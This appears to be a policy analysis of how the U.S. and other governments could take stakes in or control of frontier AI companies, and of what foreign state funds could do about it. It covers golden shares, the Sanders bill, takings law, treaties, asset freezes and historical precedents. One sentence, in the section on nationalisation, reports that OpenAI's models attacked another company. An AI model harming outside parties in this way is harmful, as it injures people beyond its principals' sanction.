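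The government has more power at U.S. Steel, although it has no economic rights there. Japan's Nippon Steel bought the whole company in June 2025 and agreed to give the government a golden share so that the purchase would pass the government's security review. A golden share is a small special share that gives a government a veto or a board seat out of proportion to its size. This one pays no dividend and the government cannot transfer it, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025). U.S. Steel needs the government's consent to move its headquarters, among other decisions, according to a memo from the law firm Cravath. S&P Global reported that Trump or his designee gives that consent while he is president, and the Treasury and Commerce departments give it at other times. In a November letter to the company, Trump (2025) appointed a Commerce Department lawyer as the government's director.

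The golden share had affected a business decision at U.S. Steel within three months, even though Nippon Steel owned the company outright. In September 2025 U.S. Steel planned to stop processing steel slabs at its plant in Granite City, Illinois. Paoli (2025), in *Trump is already wielding his ‘golden share’ authority at U.S. Steel*, reported that the administration overrode the plan. The White House said it had done so "with the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority", according to Transport Topics, a trade publication.

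A golden share like the one the US government holds in US Steel might let the president veto an AI company's release of a model or the transfer of its weights to a data centre abroad. The government could demand the US Steel share because Nippon Steel's purchase of the company needed security clearance. A state fund that buys 1 per cent of Anthropic without special rights needs no such clearance, so the government would have to use other leverage, such as an export licence or a large contract, to persuade Anthropic to issue the share.

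### OpenAI's offer of 5 per cent

On 2 July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was discussing giving the US government 5 per cent of its shares. The stake would have been worth about $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation (Ziady, 2026, *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake*). OpenAI suggested that other leading AI companies give the same percentage to a public fund. The fund would be modelled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a dividend.

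SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI* points out that OpenAI made this offer before the government asked for anything. Sam Altman has argued that the public should share in the profits from AI. OpenAI also had a more immediate motive, since the White House had just asked it to limit the release of GPT-5.6. UAO's *The State Buys In* (2026), a commentary for large investors, quotes the Financial Times as saying the offer was meant to "secure good relations with the administration".

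The talks were at an early stage, and the plan might have needed an act of Congress. In late November, Mint's *Maybe I should do it* still described the offer only as reported in July, and no agreement is publicly known. A person familiar with the matter said in July that Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a government stake, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). No share class in Anthropic's November listing belongs to the government.

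### How new shares dilute a foreign fund

The effect of OpenAI's offer on MGX would depend on where the shares came from. If the OpenAI Foundation gave away part of its own stake, MGX would own the same percentage as before. If OpenAI issued new shares, everyone else's percentage would fall. When new shares make up a fraction *f* of the enlarged company, an existing holding *h* becomes:

*h* × (1 − *f*)

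Suppose a state fund owns 2 of a company's 100 shares. To give the government 5 per cent of the enlarged company, the company would issue about 5.26 new shares, and the fund's stake would fall to 1.9 per cent. To give the government half, it would issue 100 new shares, and the fund's stake would fall to 1 per cent.

If the company is worth $1 trillion and the government pays nothing, the value of the fund's stake falls from $20 billion to $19 billion in the first case and to $10 billion in the second. If the government pays the full market price, the fund's percentage falls by the same amount, but its stake keeps its value because the company now has the government's money.

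### Senator Sanders's bill

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, proposed the 50 per cent version in the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), which he introduced on 18 June. It would apply to companies with more than $200 million in annual AI revenue, including revenue from data centres, chips and robotics as well as models. AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership* (2026) reports his estimate that the fund would be worth nearly $7 trillion and could pay every American more than $1,000 a year.

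The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would require each company to issue new shares to the Treasury until the Treasury held half of every class. Whenever the company later issued shares to investors or employees, it would have to give the Treasury an equal number. A company with other businesses would have to separate them from its AI work within 90 days, so SpaceX would have to split off xAI again.

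Read literally, the rule about classes would end the founders' control of Anthropic. It would require the company to issue a second Class F share, splitting the founders' 50.1 per cent of the general votes equally between Founder LLC and the government. The government would also get half of the Class A votes, giving it exactly 50 per cent in total (25.05 + 24.95). It could block any general vote and could win one with the support of any other shareholder. A state fund whose stake fell from 2 per cent of Class A to 1 per cent would have about 0.5 per cent of the general votes, and would decide a vote only if every other shareholder opposed the government.

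The Treasury would also receive half of the Class T stock, which the Long-Term Benefit Trust uses to elect four of the seven directors. The bill does not specify what would happen if the trust and the government supported different candidates.

A seven-member commission would cast the government's votes and choose as many directors as the government's shares allowed. Those directors could put public safety or workers' welfare ahead of profit, and other shareholders could not sue them for it. A foreign fund that wanted stricter testing might therefore get a board that agreed with it. But the fund would have less power than before to hold the board to that policy, because later presidents would appoint new commissioners from lists supplied by congressional leaders.

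TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* gave Sanders's bill "virtually no chance" of passing. The Democrats won control of Congress in the November 2026 elections, but the bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so Sanders would have to reintroduce it. Trump could then veto it.

### When a shareholder also regulates the company

The Commerce Department, which owns the Intel shares, also issues export licences. Its secretary, Howard Lutnick, signed the June order against Anthropic. TAG24, citing Semafor, reports that he wants to put any government shares in AI companies into a sovereign wealth fund. Scott Bessent, whose Treasury chairs CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investment, would rather use the shares for children's investment accounts. Under either plan, officials who decide which models may go abroad or which foreigners may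 invest could also have an interest in the companies' share prices.

A financial stake could make regulators more lenient. If the government owned 5 per cent of a company worth $1 trillion, an order that cut the company's value by a tenth would cost the government $5 billion on paper. This is a small sum in the federal budget, but it might matter more if households received dividends from the stake. The government might also favour companies it partly owns over their rivals. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, compared the government to a referee with "a personal stake in the teams" in comments to CBS News.

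Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, thinks a small public stake could make AI companies more accountable if a separate fund holds it and the fund's votes are capped or suspended. Independent regulators would still set safety rules through ordinary law. Such a fund would reduce the government's conflict of interest as both shareholder and regulator, though the president and Congress would still benefit politically from a rising share price.

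A 5 per cent stake would change the government's incentives much more than its power. Anthropic changed Fable 5's safeguards for the government when it owned none of the company's shares. Mint reported that Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive in November 2026, less than two weeks after dismissing him, allegedly after intense lobbying from the White House. The government owned no part of Nvidia either. A foreign fund might benefit financially from having the government as a fellow shareholder, since both would want the share price to rise. But if they disagreed about a safety rule, the company would have far more reason to please the government, which could also grant or refuse its licences.

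### What the Constitution protects

The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation, and it also protects foreigners. During the First World War, the American government requisitioned shipbuilding contracts belonging to a Russian shipping company. In *Russian Volunteer Fleet v. United States* (1931), the Supreme Court held that the company was entitled to compensation as a friendly foreigner, even though the United States did not recognise the Soviet government.

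An investor that is part of a foreign state has a less certain claim. The Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that "private property" can include land owned by an American city, but it has not decided whether the term covers shares owned by a foreign government. The Fifth Amendment also promises due process, meaning fair procedure, to every "person", but the D.C. Circuit held in 2002 that a foreign state is not a person for this purpose, and later applied the same rule to bodies that a state closely controls. Because GIC and Temasek are companies separate from their government, they probably have a stronger position than an investor that is legally part of one.

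Compensation is normally the market value of the property when the government takes it. If Congress had bought out GIC's reported 1 per cent of Anthropic at the first-day closing price, GIC would have received about $13 billion. It would have had no claim for losing its vote, or for losing its access to executives such as Dario Amodei, because the chance to argue with them about safety testing has no market price.

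Courts can return control of a company to its owners if the government had no authority to take it. In April 1952 President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that he could not do this without authority from Congress or the Constitution, and the companies got their mills back. Congress can still authorise a seizure, and Pete Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic relied on an existing statute. Even if a court reversed a seizure, a foreign fund would recover only its old rights, which at Anthropic do not include the power to decide an ordinary vote.

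The government can also destroy much of a share's value without taking the share itself. In *Pennsylvania Coal Co. v. Mahon* (1922), the Supreme Court held that regulation that "goes too far" counts as a taking. Since *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), courts have usually weighed three factors: how much the rule costs the owner, how far it upsets the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and what kind of action the government took.

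An investor challenging the June export order would probably fail this test. The order lasted 18 days, and Anthropic was worth more in November than in May. Anyone who has invested since June also knew that Washington could restrict the company's models. A permanent ban on selling the models abroad would give investors a better case, but courts often uphold national security rules even when they are expensive for business.

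Dilution is even harder to challenge, especially if the company agreed to it. In 2008 the government demanded 79.9 per cent of the insurer AIG in return for an $85 billion rescue loan. Starr International, a large AIG shareholder, sued over the value it had lost. In 2017 a federal appeals court dismissed its challenge to the terms of the rescue because the claim belonged to AIG, whose board had decided not to sue. If OpenAI chose to issue new shares to the government, MGX would face the same difficulty.

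Sanders's bill would not require the companies' consent, but it calls the transfer an excise tax, and courts do not normally treat taxes as takings. Opponents would argue that handing over half of a company is confiscation, whatever Congress calls it. There is no close precedent for a tax that companies must pay in new shares, so either side could win.

Due process can give an investor a hearing without letting it keep its investment. Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese citizens, bought wind farm projects near a restricted naval site in Oregon, and President Obama ordered it to sell them in 2012. In *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that the government should have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and let it respond. The court did not decide whether the projects threatened national security, and Ralls settled in 2015 without operating the wind farms. A foreign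 state's fund ordered to sell its stake in Anthropic could demand the same procedure, if a court accepted that the fund was a "person" protected by the Due Process Clause.

### Which countries have treaty protection

A treaty can give an investor an additional claim that does not depend on American constitutional law. Of the states with known holdings in frontier AI companies, only Singapore and Oman appear to have modern investment treaties with the United States.

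| Investor's state | Agreement with the United States | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Free trade agreement, in force since 2004 | Compensation for expropriation; investors can bring claims to international arbitration |
| Oman | Free trade agreement, in force since 2009 | Much the same as Singapore's |
| Norway | Friendship and commerce treaty of 1928 | Just compensation for property, but no arbitration for investors |
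| UAE, Qatar and Saudi Arabia | Agreements to hold trade and investment talks | No comparable right to compensation or arbitration |

Singapore's agreement covers both direct expropriation and measures with the same effect, and it defines investors broadly enough that GIC and Temasek should qualify. The Norwegian treaty is less useful because it was written with private citizens and companies in mind, not a state fund. MGX and QIA have to rely mainly on American law and their governments' diplomacy.

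Arbitrators under the Singaporean and Omani agreements can award damages or order the return of property, but a state ordered to return property may pay damages instead. The United States could therefore keep the shares and still comply fully with an award against it. The United States had not lost an arbitration of this kind by the end of 2024, so a fund could not count on winning damages.

National security exceptions weaken the treaties further. Singapore's agreement permits measures that a state "considers necessary" to protect its essential security. Arbitrators might still ask whether the United States had invoked this exception in good faith, but they would have little room to overrule its judgment. Officials already describe the most capable models as a security matter, so the government would have an obvious argument for taking control of a company that trains them.

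### Freezing shares and votes

The president can make a foreign state's shares unusable without taking ownership of them. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets him freeze foreign property after declaring a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. He can block the sale of shares and the exercise of "any right, power, or privilege" connected with them, including voting rights. The owner keeps legal title, but dividends normally go into a blocked account. The act permits permanent confiscation only in narrow circumstances, such as when the United States is at war or under attack.

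The United States used this power against Libya on 25 February 2011, while Muammar Gaddafi's forces were attacking protesters. Within days it had frozen at least $30 billion belonging to the Libyan government, including assets of its sovereign wealth fund, the Libyan Investment Authority. In Britain, the publisher Pearson, which then owned the Financial Times, also treated the fund's stake of about 3 per cent in Pearson as frozen.

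Much of the fund's money was still frozen in 2025, years after Gaddafi's fall, although the United States had released most other Libyan government assets in December 2011. The United Nations Security Council wanted to preserve the fund's money for the Libyan people while rival groups fought over the country.

Owners seldom get compensation when the government freezes their assets. During earlier sanctions against Libya, the Treasury listed a Cypriot businessman as acting for the Libyan government, which prevented him from exercising his stock options in an American energy company before they expired. In *Paradissiotis v. United States* (2002), a federal appeals court held that this was not a taking. A fund would thus have a stronger claim to compensation if the government seized its shares than if the government froze them.

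A freeze of Norwegian or Singaporean assets is very unlikely while those countries remain close American partners. The risk is still low for the Gulf states, but it is higher because a war or a change of government could quickly alter their relations with Washington. The power to freeze assets also limits what a fund can do in a serious dispute over an AI company, since the fund knows that Washington could freeze the rest of its American investments.

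### How likely nationalisation is

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the American government would take charge of building the most advanced AI by 2027 or 2028, once officials understood its military importance. Kalash considers outright seizure unlikely in most democracies, but argues that nationalisation has already begun through equity stakes, export controls, public contracts and security vetoes. That definition is too broad to be much use in analysing ownership, because it would count almost every defence supplier as partly nationalised, but it describes how the government could come to direct an AI company without announcing that it had taken control.

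Recent events have made some form of government ownership more plausible. Trump and Sanders, who disagree on most other issues, have both shown interest in public stakes. OpenAI's models have attacked another company, and a worse incident could persuade Congress to act quickly. A financial collapse could also lead to government ownership. In 2009 the government put nearly $50 billion into General Motors, which was close to bankruptcy, and received roughly 60 per cent of the company. OpenAI has committed to spending more than $1.4 trillion on data centres and expected to lose about $14 billion in 2026, according to UAO, so it might need a rescue if investors stopped funding it.

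Cost is a strong argument against nationalisation while the companies are doing well. Buying half of Anthropic at its first-day closing value would cost about $650 billion, more than twenty times what the Trump administration has spent on all its stakes. The government would also need the staff to stay, and OpenAI's employees threatened to leave together in 2023. Trump has promised not to "stifle" AI, and Democrats in the next Congress plan to investigate the stakes he has already taken. Even the Intel deal may lack a secure legal basis, since Intel warned that Congress or the courts could later decide it was unauthorised.

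The government can also get much of what it wants without owning anything, as the June order showed. UAO estimated a 45 per cent chance of a limited public stake in OpenAI, or a similar pilot, over 12 to 24 months, and a 25 per cent chance of no equity deal. These figures are guesses, but none of UAO's five scenarios had the government taking control of a company. Its ranking of the scenarios seems right unless there is a disaster.

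A foreign shareholder that wants a say over safety has more reason to worry about the US government taking a golden share than about seizure. The government could take one without buying anyone out, and because the shareholder would still own all its shares, it would have little basis for demanding compensation.

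## Host governments that overrode foreign owners in other industries and countries

The United States has not taken a foreign state's shares in a frontier AI company, but governments have overridden foreign owners in the uranium, car, chip and internet industries. Most of those owners held stakes far larger than the 1 per cent of Anthropic that GIC reportedly owns, and two owned their companies outright.

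| Company and host state | What the foreign owner held | What governments and courts did | What the owner kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurodif, France | Iran: 10% indirectly, and a right to 10% of the output | Froze repayment of Iran's loan, then refused to deliver uranium | The shares, without any right to uranium or technology |
| Fiat, Italy | Libya: about 15% and two board seats | The United States withheld defence work; Italy pressed for a buyout | About $3 billion from the sale |
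| Nexperia, Netherlands | Wingtech of China: all the shares | Suspended the chief executive and gave the votes to an administrator | Legal title, and the right to go to court |
| Manus, registered in Singapore but claimed by China | Meta: the whole company | China ordered the parties to cancel the purchase | No stake in Manus |
| Yandex, Russia | Investors in a Dutch parent company | Russia demanded a discount of at least half on any sale | Cash, some of the parent's own shares and four businesses outside Russia |

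### Iran's share of a French uranium plant

Eurodif was a joint venture that built a uranium enrichment plant in southern France in the 1970s. Enrichment raises the concentration of the isotope that reactors use as fuel. Iran owned 40 per cent of Sofidif, a Franco-Iranian company that owned 25 per cent of Eurodif, which gave Iran an indirect stake of 10 per cent. That stake entitled Iran to a tenth of the plant's output, according to the French Court of Cassation's *Iran (Islamic Republic of) and Others v Société Eurodif* (1989). Iran also lent $1 billion to the French Atomic Energy Commission, and the French state guaranteed repayment.

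This arrangement gave France a larger share of Eurodif's votes than of its economic interest. A 1977 American report, quoted in FAS's *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif*, put France's direct stake at 28 per cent. France also owned 60 per cent of Sofidif, which held another 25 per cent of Eurodif. If Sofidif voted as France wished, France controlled 53 per cent of Eurodif's votes with only 43 per cent of the economic interest. The 10-point difference was Iran's indirect stake, held through Sofidif.

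Iran had no access to the technology either. Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment* points out that only France, as the host, knew how the enrichment process worked, which made it hard for the other partners to judge decisions such as whether to invest in new equipment. A state fund that owns shares in an AI company but cannot see its test results has much the same difficulty.

Iran broke the agreement first. After the revolution of 1979, its new government abandoned the nuclear programme, stopped paying and said it no longer wanted the uranium. Eurodif and Sofidif began arbitration and persuaded a Paris court to freeze the money that France owed Iran on the loan, provisionally nine billion francs, as security for their claims. Iran argued that the money was immune because it belonged to a foreign state. An appeal court agreed in 1982, but the Court of Cassation, France's highest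 civil court, overturned that decision in 1984 and ruled against Iran again in 1989. The money was not immune because Iran had lent it for a commercial project and the companies' claims arose from the same project.

The governments were negotiating at the same time. They announced a first agreement in October 1986, under which France repaid $330 million, according to MEES's *Majlis Approves Arbitration for Eurodif Dispute* (1987). The Christian Science Monitor's *Hope for hostages in settlement of Iranian loan* reported that French officials hoped Iran would then help free French hostages in Lebanon. The hostages gave Iran bargaining power unrelated to its shares.

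In July 1991 France and Iran were about to sign a final settlement when, according to French newspapers, Iran asked for enriched uranium after all. The Los Angeles Times' *Iranian Request for Uranium Brings Talks With France to a Halt* reported that Iran's foreign minister went home without a deal. France maintained that the supply contract had expired in 1990. Iran settled at the end of 1991 for $1.6 billion in all, including interest. American prices were by then about two and a half times their 1975 level, so Iran got back about two-thirds of the purchasing power it had lent.

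Iran kept its shares, but the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2007) said that under the 1991 agreements they gave Iran no access to technology and no right to uranium. The shares still paid dividends until France blocked them, after the United Nations Security Council ordered states to freeze the Iranian atomic agency's funds. The plant closed in 2012 without delivering any fuel to Iran. Sofidif still appears in Orano's *Annual Activity Report 2025*.

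### Libya's profitable exit from Fiat

In December 1976, when the Italian carmaker Fiat was short of cash, a Libyan state bank announced a $415 million investment in the company (Reuters, 1976). Time's *At Last, Ciao to Gaddafi* puts the price of the shares at $320 million, so the larger figure probably included loans or bonds. Libya received two of the 15 seats on Fiat's board, and by 1986 it owned 15.2 per cent of the company, according to the reference series Country Studies. MEES's *Libya Will Not Dilute Fiat Stake* reported that Fiat's managing director, Cesare Romiti, described Libya's role as purely financial. There is no sign that the two directors changed what Fiat made or who it sold to.

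Fiat still lost business because of the stake. The Pentagon withheld a $7.9 million contract for 178 Marine Corps earthmovers because the Reagan administration did not want American money to reach Muammar Gaddafi's government even indirectly, according to Time's *Fiat's Silent Partners*. Libya could not have met this objection by giving up its votes and board seats, because it would still have shared in Fiat's profits.

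That one contract was tiny compared with Fiat's $18 billion in annual sales. But Fiat also hoped to work on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's planned missile defence system, and the Libyan shareholding was an obstacle, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Libya to Sell 15.9% Share in Italian Auto Company*. Fiat had won an order for combat tractors only by agreeing to set up an American trading company to handle it, the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported.

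Fiat's chairman, Gianni Agnelli, spent nearly a year trying to remove Libya as a shareholder, but Libya used the power that came from owning the shares and refused to sell. When it left in September 1986, presumably because low oil prices had left it short of money, it received about $3 billion, roughly seven times the investment it had announced ten years earlier. Libya became a shareholder again in 2002, when it bought 2 per cent of Fiat, according to MEES's *Libyan Government Buys 2% Stake In Fiat* (2002).

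Italy's government also wanted Libya out of Fiat, but the pressure that hurt the company came from a foreign customer, the American military. For SpaceX or OpenAI, the U.S. government is both the host state and the main military customer. If Washington objected to Abu Dhabi profiting from either company, as it once objected to Libya profiting from Fiat, that company might try to buy out MGX before any law required it to.

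### Nexperia

Wingtech, a Chinese electronics company, owned all of the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia through a holding company, Yuching. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister used a 1952 emergency supply law to give himself power to block or reverse Nexperia's decisions. He feared that its chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng, was moving production and know-how to China.

The next day, members of Nexperia's board asked the Enterprise Chamber, an Amsterdam court that handles company disputes, to intervene. They alleged that Zhang had favoured affiliated Chinese companies. That same day, the court suspended him, appointed an independent director and placed Wingtech's shares under an administrator, according to the law firm CMS. Within two days, Wingtech had lost all control of Nexperia, although it still owned the shares.

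China responded in October by blocking exports of Nexperia's chips. Nexperia made many of its wafers in Europe but sent most of them to China for packaging, and carmakers around the world used the finished chips. Honda had to stop some production. China lifted the ban after Donald Trump met Xi Jinping at the end of October. In November the Dutch government gave up its emergency powers over the company as a "show of goodwill", according to The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*.

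China's leverage came from its export law and the factory's location in China, not from Wingtech's shares. Beijing could have stopped the factory's shipments even if Dutch pension funds had owned Nexperia. That leverage did not restore Wingtech's rights as owner, because the court's measures stayed in force after the minister withdrew. On 11 February 2026 the court ordered an investigation and kept Zhang suspended. It found indications that he had changed the company's strategy without consulting colleagues, under the threat of sanctions, and that Nexperia had stopped honouring agreements with the Dutch economics ministry.

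Nexperia's Dutch head office has the same problem in China. It owns all or nearly all of its Chinese subsidiaries, but they stopped following its instructions in October 2025. Evertiq's *Wingtech sues Nexperia leadership* (2026) reports that they were making chips on their own by March 2026. In August, a court in the Chinese city of Dongguan froze shares in five of the group's Chinese companies until 2029. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets* (2026) reports that Nexperia says it does not control those businesses. In both countries, the people who run the factories follow local courts and officials, regardless of who owns the shares.

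The dispute was still unresolved in mid-November 2026. In Dongguan, Wingtech was claiming 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) from Nexperia and three of its executives under a Chinese law against foreign sanctions. In the Netherlands, Nexperia was claiming about $2 billion from Wingtech, Zhang and the Chinese subsidiary, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026). On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber told Wingtech to withdraw some of its Chinese claims or face penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech said it would appeal and that the ruling had no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026).

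Wingtech can still argue its case in Dutch courts. In May, Yuching asked a court in Arnhem to question Nexperia's senior executives as witnesses, according to a Nexperia statement (2026). But losing control of Nexperia has badly hurt Wingtech. Its revenue fell by more than 90 per cent in the first half of 2026, and its auditor could not verify 57 per cent of its assets. Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026) reported that Wingtech's share price had fallen by more than 70 per cent this year.

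### Contracts and golden shares in China

China restricts foreign ownership of internet businesses, so foreigners who invest in a company such as Alibaba usually own shares in a holding company, often in the Cayman Islands, rather than in the business that has the licences. The holding company's Chinese subsidiary signs contracts with that business, which lawyers call a variable interest entity. Chinese citizens, often the founders, own the business on paper. These owners sign over their votes to the subsidiary, pledge their shares to it as security, and give it an option to buy the business if the law ever allows. The business also pays its profits to the subsidiary as fees.

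Investors in this structure depend on the paper owners and the Chinese authorities to respect the contracts. In 2011 Yahoo, which owned about 43 per cent of Alibaba, disclosed that Alibaba's online payment business, Alipay, now belonged to a company controlled by Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma. Ma said that central bank rules required Chinese ownership. Yahoo and Japan's SoftBank together owned well over half of Alibaba, but they did not get Alipay back and instead accepted an agreement that would pay Alibaba between $2 billion and $6 billion if Alipay was later listed or sold.

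The Chinese state can get more influence from a 1 per cent stake than Yahoo got from its 43 per cent of Alibaba. State-backed funds have bought golden shares of about 1 per cent in subsidiaries of Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, three companies that develop AI models. The stake in ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, bought in 2021, came with one of three board seats, which went to a government official. GIC got no board seat with its stake in Anthropic, which is reportedly also 1 per cent.

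The stakes are about the same size, but Chinese authorities also license these companies, censor what they publish and could close them, so an official on the board can rely on power the government already has. The U.S. government likewise obtained its golden share in U.S. Steel through its power to block a takeover. Singapore has no such power over Anthropic, so even a board seat would give GIC's representative much less influence.

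Saudi Arabia has a small financial interest in Chinese AI. Prosperity7, the Saudi fund that reportedly had to sell its shares in the American start-up Rain AI, joined a 2024 funding round in Zhipu, which makes the GLM models. The round reportedly raised about $400 million at a valuation of around $3 billion, so its investors together received roughly 13 per cent of the company. Nothing suggests that Prosperity7 got a say in what Zhipu builds or whom it serves. Zhipu listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, so early investors can easily sell their shares.

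The Chinese government has become more wary of American investors. They now need its approval before they invest in major AI companies, including ByteDance, Moonshot AI and StepFun, according to IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal*.

### Meta's purchase of Manus

Manus is an AI agent that browses the internet and writes reports. The start-up behind it, Butterfly Effect, began in China in 2022, raised money from the American investment firm Benchmark and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. That December, the American company Meta bought the start-up, which was by then Singaporean on paper, for about $2 billion.

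China claimed authority over Meta's purchase of the AI startup Manus because engineers in Beijing and Wuhan had developed the technology. In March 2026 it barred two of Manus's founders from leaving the country. On 27 April its economic planning agency ordered the parties to cancel the purchase, even though Meta had already built some of the technology into its own products. Meta replied that the deal "complied fully with applicable law", according to the Associated Press's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026).

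By June, after China's order, Meta had cut its operational and data ties with Manus (Lee, 2026, *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*). In August, Meta was preparing to unwind the purchase completely, and Manus told affected users that it would delete data they had created since the takeover (*Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal*, 2026). The order had more effect than was expected by someone briefed on the decision, who had told the Financial Times that a finished deal was hard to reverse and that the order was more a warning and a bargaining chip before a summit between Xi and Trump (The Decoder, *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*).

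Meta gave up a company it owned even though that company was outside China. China could put pressure on the founders directly, and it probably also had some power over Meta, because Chinese advertisers supplied about a tenth of Meta's revenue. The United States could make a similar claim on an American AI laboratory if a foreign investor tried to move it abroad, because most of the staff would be in California and the models would still fall under American export law.

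### Yandex

Russia forced foreign investors out of Yandex, its largest internet company, by controlling the terms on which they could sell. The Russian businesses belonged to a Dutch parent, Yandex N.V., whose shares traded in New York. The Kremlin already had some protection against a foreign takeover. From 2009 the state-owned bank Sberbank held a golden share that let it block the sale of a large stake, and in 2019 a new foundation took over this role with wider powers.

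After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, it made foreign companies seek permission to leave, charged them exit taxes and demanded a discount of at least 50 per cent on their assets. Negotiations over Yandex took about two years, and the owners faced the risk of nationalisation throughout, according to *Yandex split finalised as Russian assets sold*, a Reuters story published by XM. That risk was credible because Russia put the local businesses of Danone and Carlsberg under state management in July 2023.

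In February 2024 Yandex NV, the parent company, agreed to sell all its Russian businesses to a group of Russian investors for 475 billion roubles ($5.2 billion), and the Kremlin welcomed the deal, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex NV Says Completed First Phase of Russian Divestment* (2024). The price reflected a discount of at least half, which implies that the businesses were worth at least $10.4 billion. Nebius' *YNV announces successful completion of the divestment of its Russia-based businesses* reported that the parent received $2.8 billion in cash and 162.5 million of its own shares. Yandex NV also kept four AI-related businesses outside Russia, including a cloud company, and renamed itself Nebius.

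The United States has no general rule that makes foreigners sell at a discount, so a state fund's investment in Anthropic is much safer than the investments of Yandex's owners were.

### Which lessons apply to American AI companies

Disputes such as Eurodif and Nexperia show how much control shares give an owner once a government objects, but they probably make foreign ownership look riskier than it usually is, because owners whom governments leave alone attract less attention. Naspers, a South African media company, bought 46.5 per cent of Tencent in 2001 for about $32 million. Its investment arm still owns more than a fifth of Tencent and has made an enormous profit without a public fight with Beijing over control.

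The Ralls case and Anthropic's partial victory over the Pentagon suggest that American courts would protect a foreign fund better than Chinese or Russian courts would. But a judgment offers little protection if the government ignores it, as Orano, the French company that inherited Eurodif's business, found in Niger. Orano lost control of its uranium mines there in December 2024. An international tribunal ruled in its favour in September 2025, yet Orano complained that a shipment of uranium later left one of the mines anyway.

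Independent courts are less help to an owner that wants to keep control than to one that wants its money back. Governments generally obey the courts in France and the Netherlands, but French judges froze Iran's money and Dutch judges took away Wingtech's votes. Iran recovered most of the real value of its loan, and Wingtech can still sue, but neither got back the rights that had made its investment strategically useful. An American judge would be less likely than a Dutch one to transfer a shareholder's votes. Delaware courts can appoint a custodian when a company is deadlocked, but they normally let owners keep their votes even if the company is badly run. The greater risk to a foreign state in the United States is that the president can freeze its property.

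A host's need for foreign capital also protects foreign owners, but that need can disappear. Fiat welcomed Libya as a shareholder while it was losing money, but wanted Libya out once the company had recovered. By 2024 Russia had few Western investors left to frighten. The United States has far more to lose, because foreigners own well over $15 trillion of American shares, and many of them might demand higher returns if Washington seized a friendly state's holding in an AI company. But most of those investors care about profits and would hardly notice if Washington stopped Singapore's GIC from seeing safety tests. The country's need for capital therefore protects GIC's money much better than its influence.

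None of the state funds' home countries has as much leverage over Washington as the Chinese factories gave Beijing over the Netherlands. Qatar may come closest, since in recent years it has produced roughly a third of the world's helium, which chipmakers need. It could threaten to restrict exports whether or not QIA owned AI shares. Owning them would make the threat more expensive to carry out, because a chip shortage would reduce the value of QIA's stakes in Anthropic and SpaceX.

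## Treaties and company structures meant to give foreign states a say

Iran's shares in Eurodif gave it no control over French uranium. Urenco, another European enrichment company, has had owners from three countries since the early 1970s, and each country's government can still veto its exports. That veto comes from a treaty, so a government would keep it even if it owned no shares.

### How three governments supervise Urenco

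Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands signed the Treaty of Almelo in March 1970. All three had been developing gas centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas, and they agreed to exploit the technology through joint companies. The British and Dutch governments now each own a third of Urenco, and the German energy companies RWE and E.ON each own a sixth.

A Joint Committee with one representative from each of the three governments supervises Urenco and can act only if all three agree. Under the treaty, whose text is in the UK Government's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971), the committee decides on any export of equipment, materials or know-how to other countries. It also decides on secrecy, the sites of major plants, changes in the company's composition, and safeguards (the checks meant to stop anyone diverting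 uranium to weapons). Its directives bind Urenco, but the company says the committee has no role in day-to-day operations.

The German government could therefore block a sale of Urenco's enrichment equipment to Brazil without owning any shares in the company. The government has much less say over ordinary business. In 2020 Urenco was promoting new reactors in Britain and the Netherlands while Germany was closing its own. The German economics ministry said business decisions were for shareholders alone, according to taz's *Großbritannien und Niederlande*. RWE said its stake in Urenco was purely financial. The Carnegie Endowment (2013) relied on the same division of powers when it judged that a sale of Urenco shares would probably not spread nuclear weapons, because the governments remained responsible for protecting the technology.

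The treaty also requires Urenco to try to meet every order for enrichment from customers in the three countries, even if it has to build new capacity. Urenco must fill the order if the customer's country pays whatever part of the extra cost nobody else will cover. No state fund is publicly known to have a comparable promise of access from an AI company.

Enforcement is weaker than these terms suggest. A member government can take a dispute to arbitration, but any other member can block it by objecting on security grounds. After the first ten years, any member can leave on one year's notice, although its duties on weapons and secrecy continue until the members agree on replacements.

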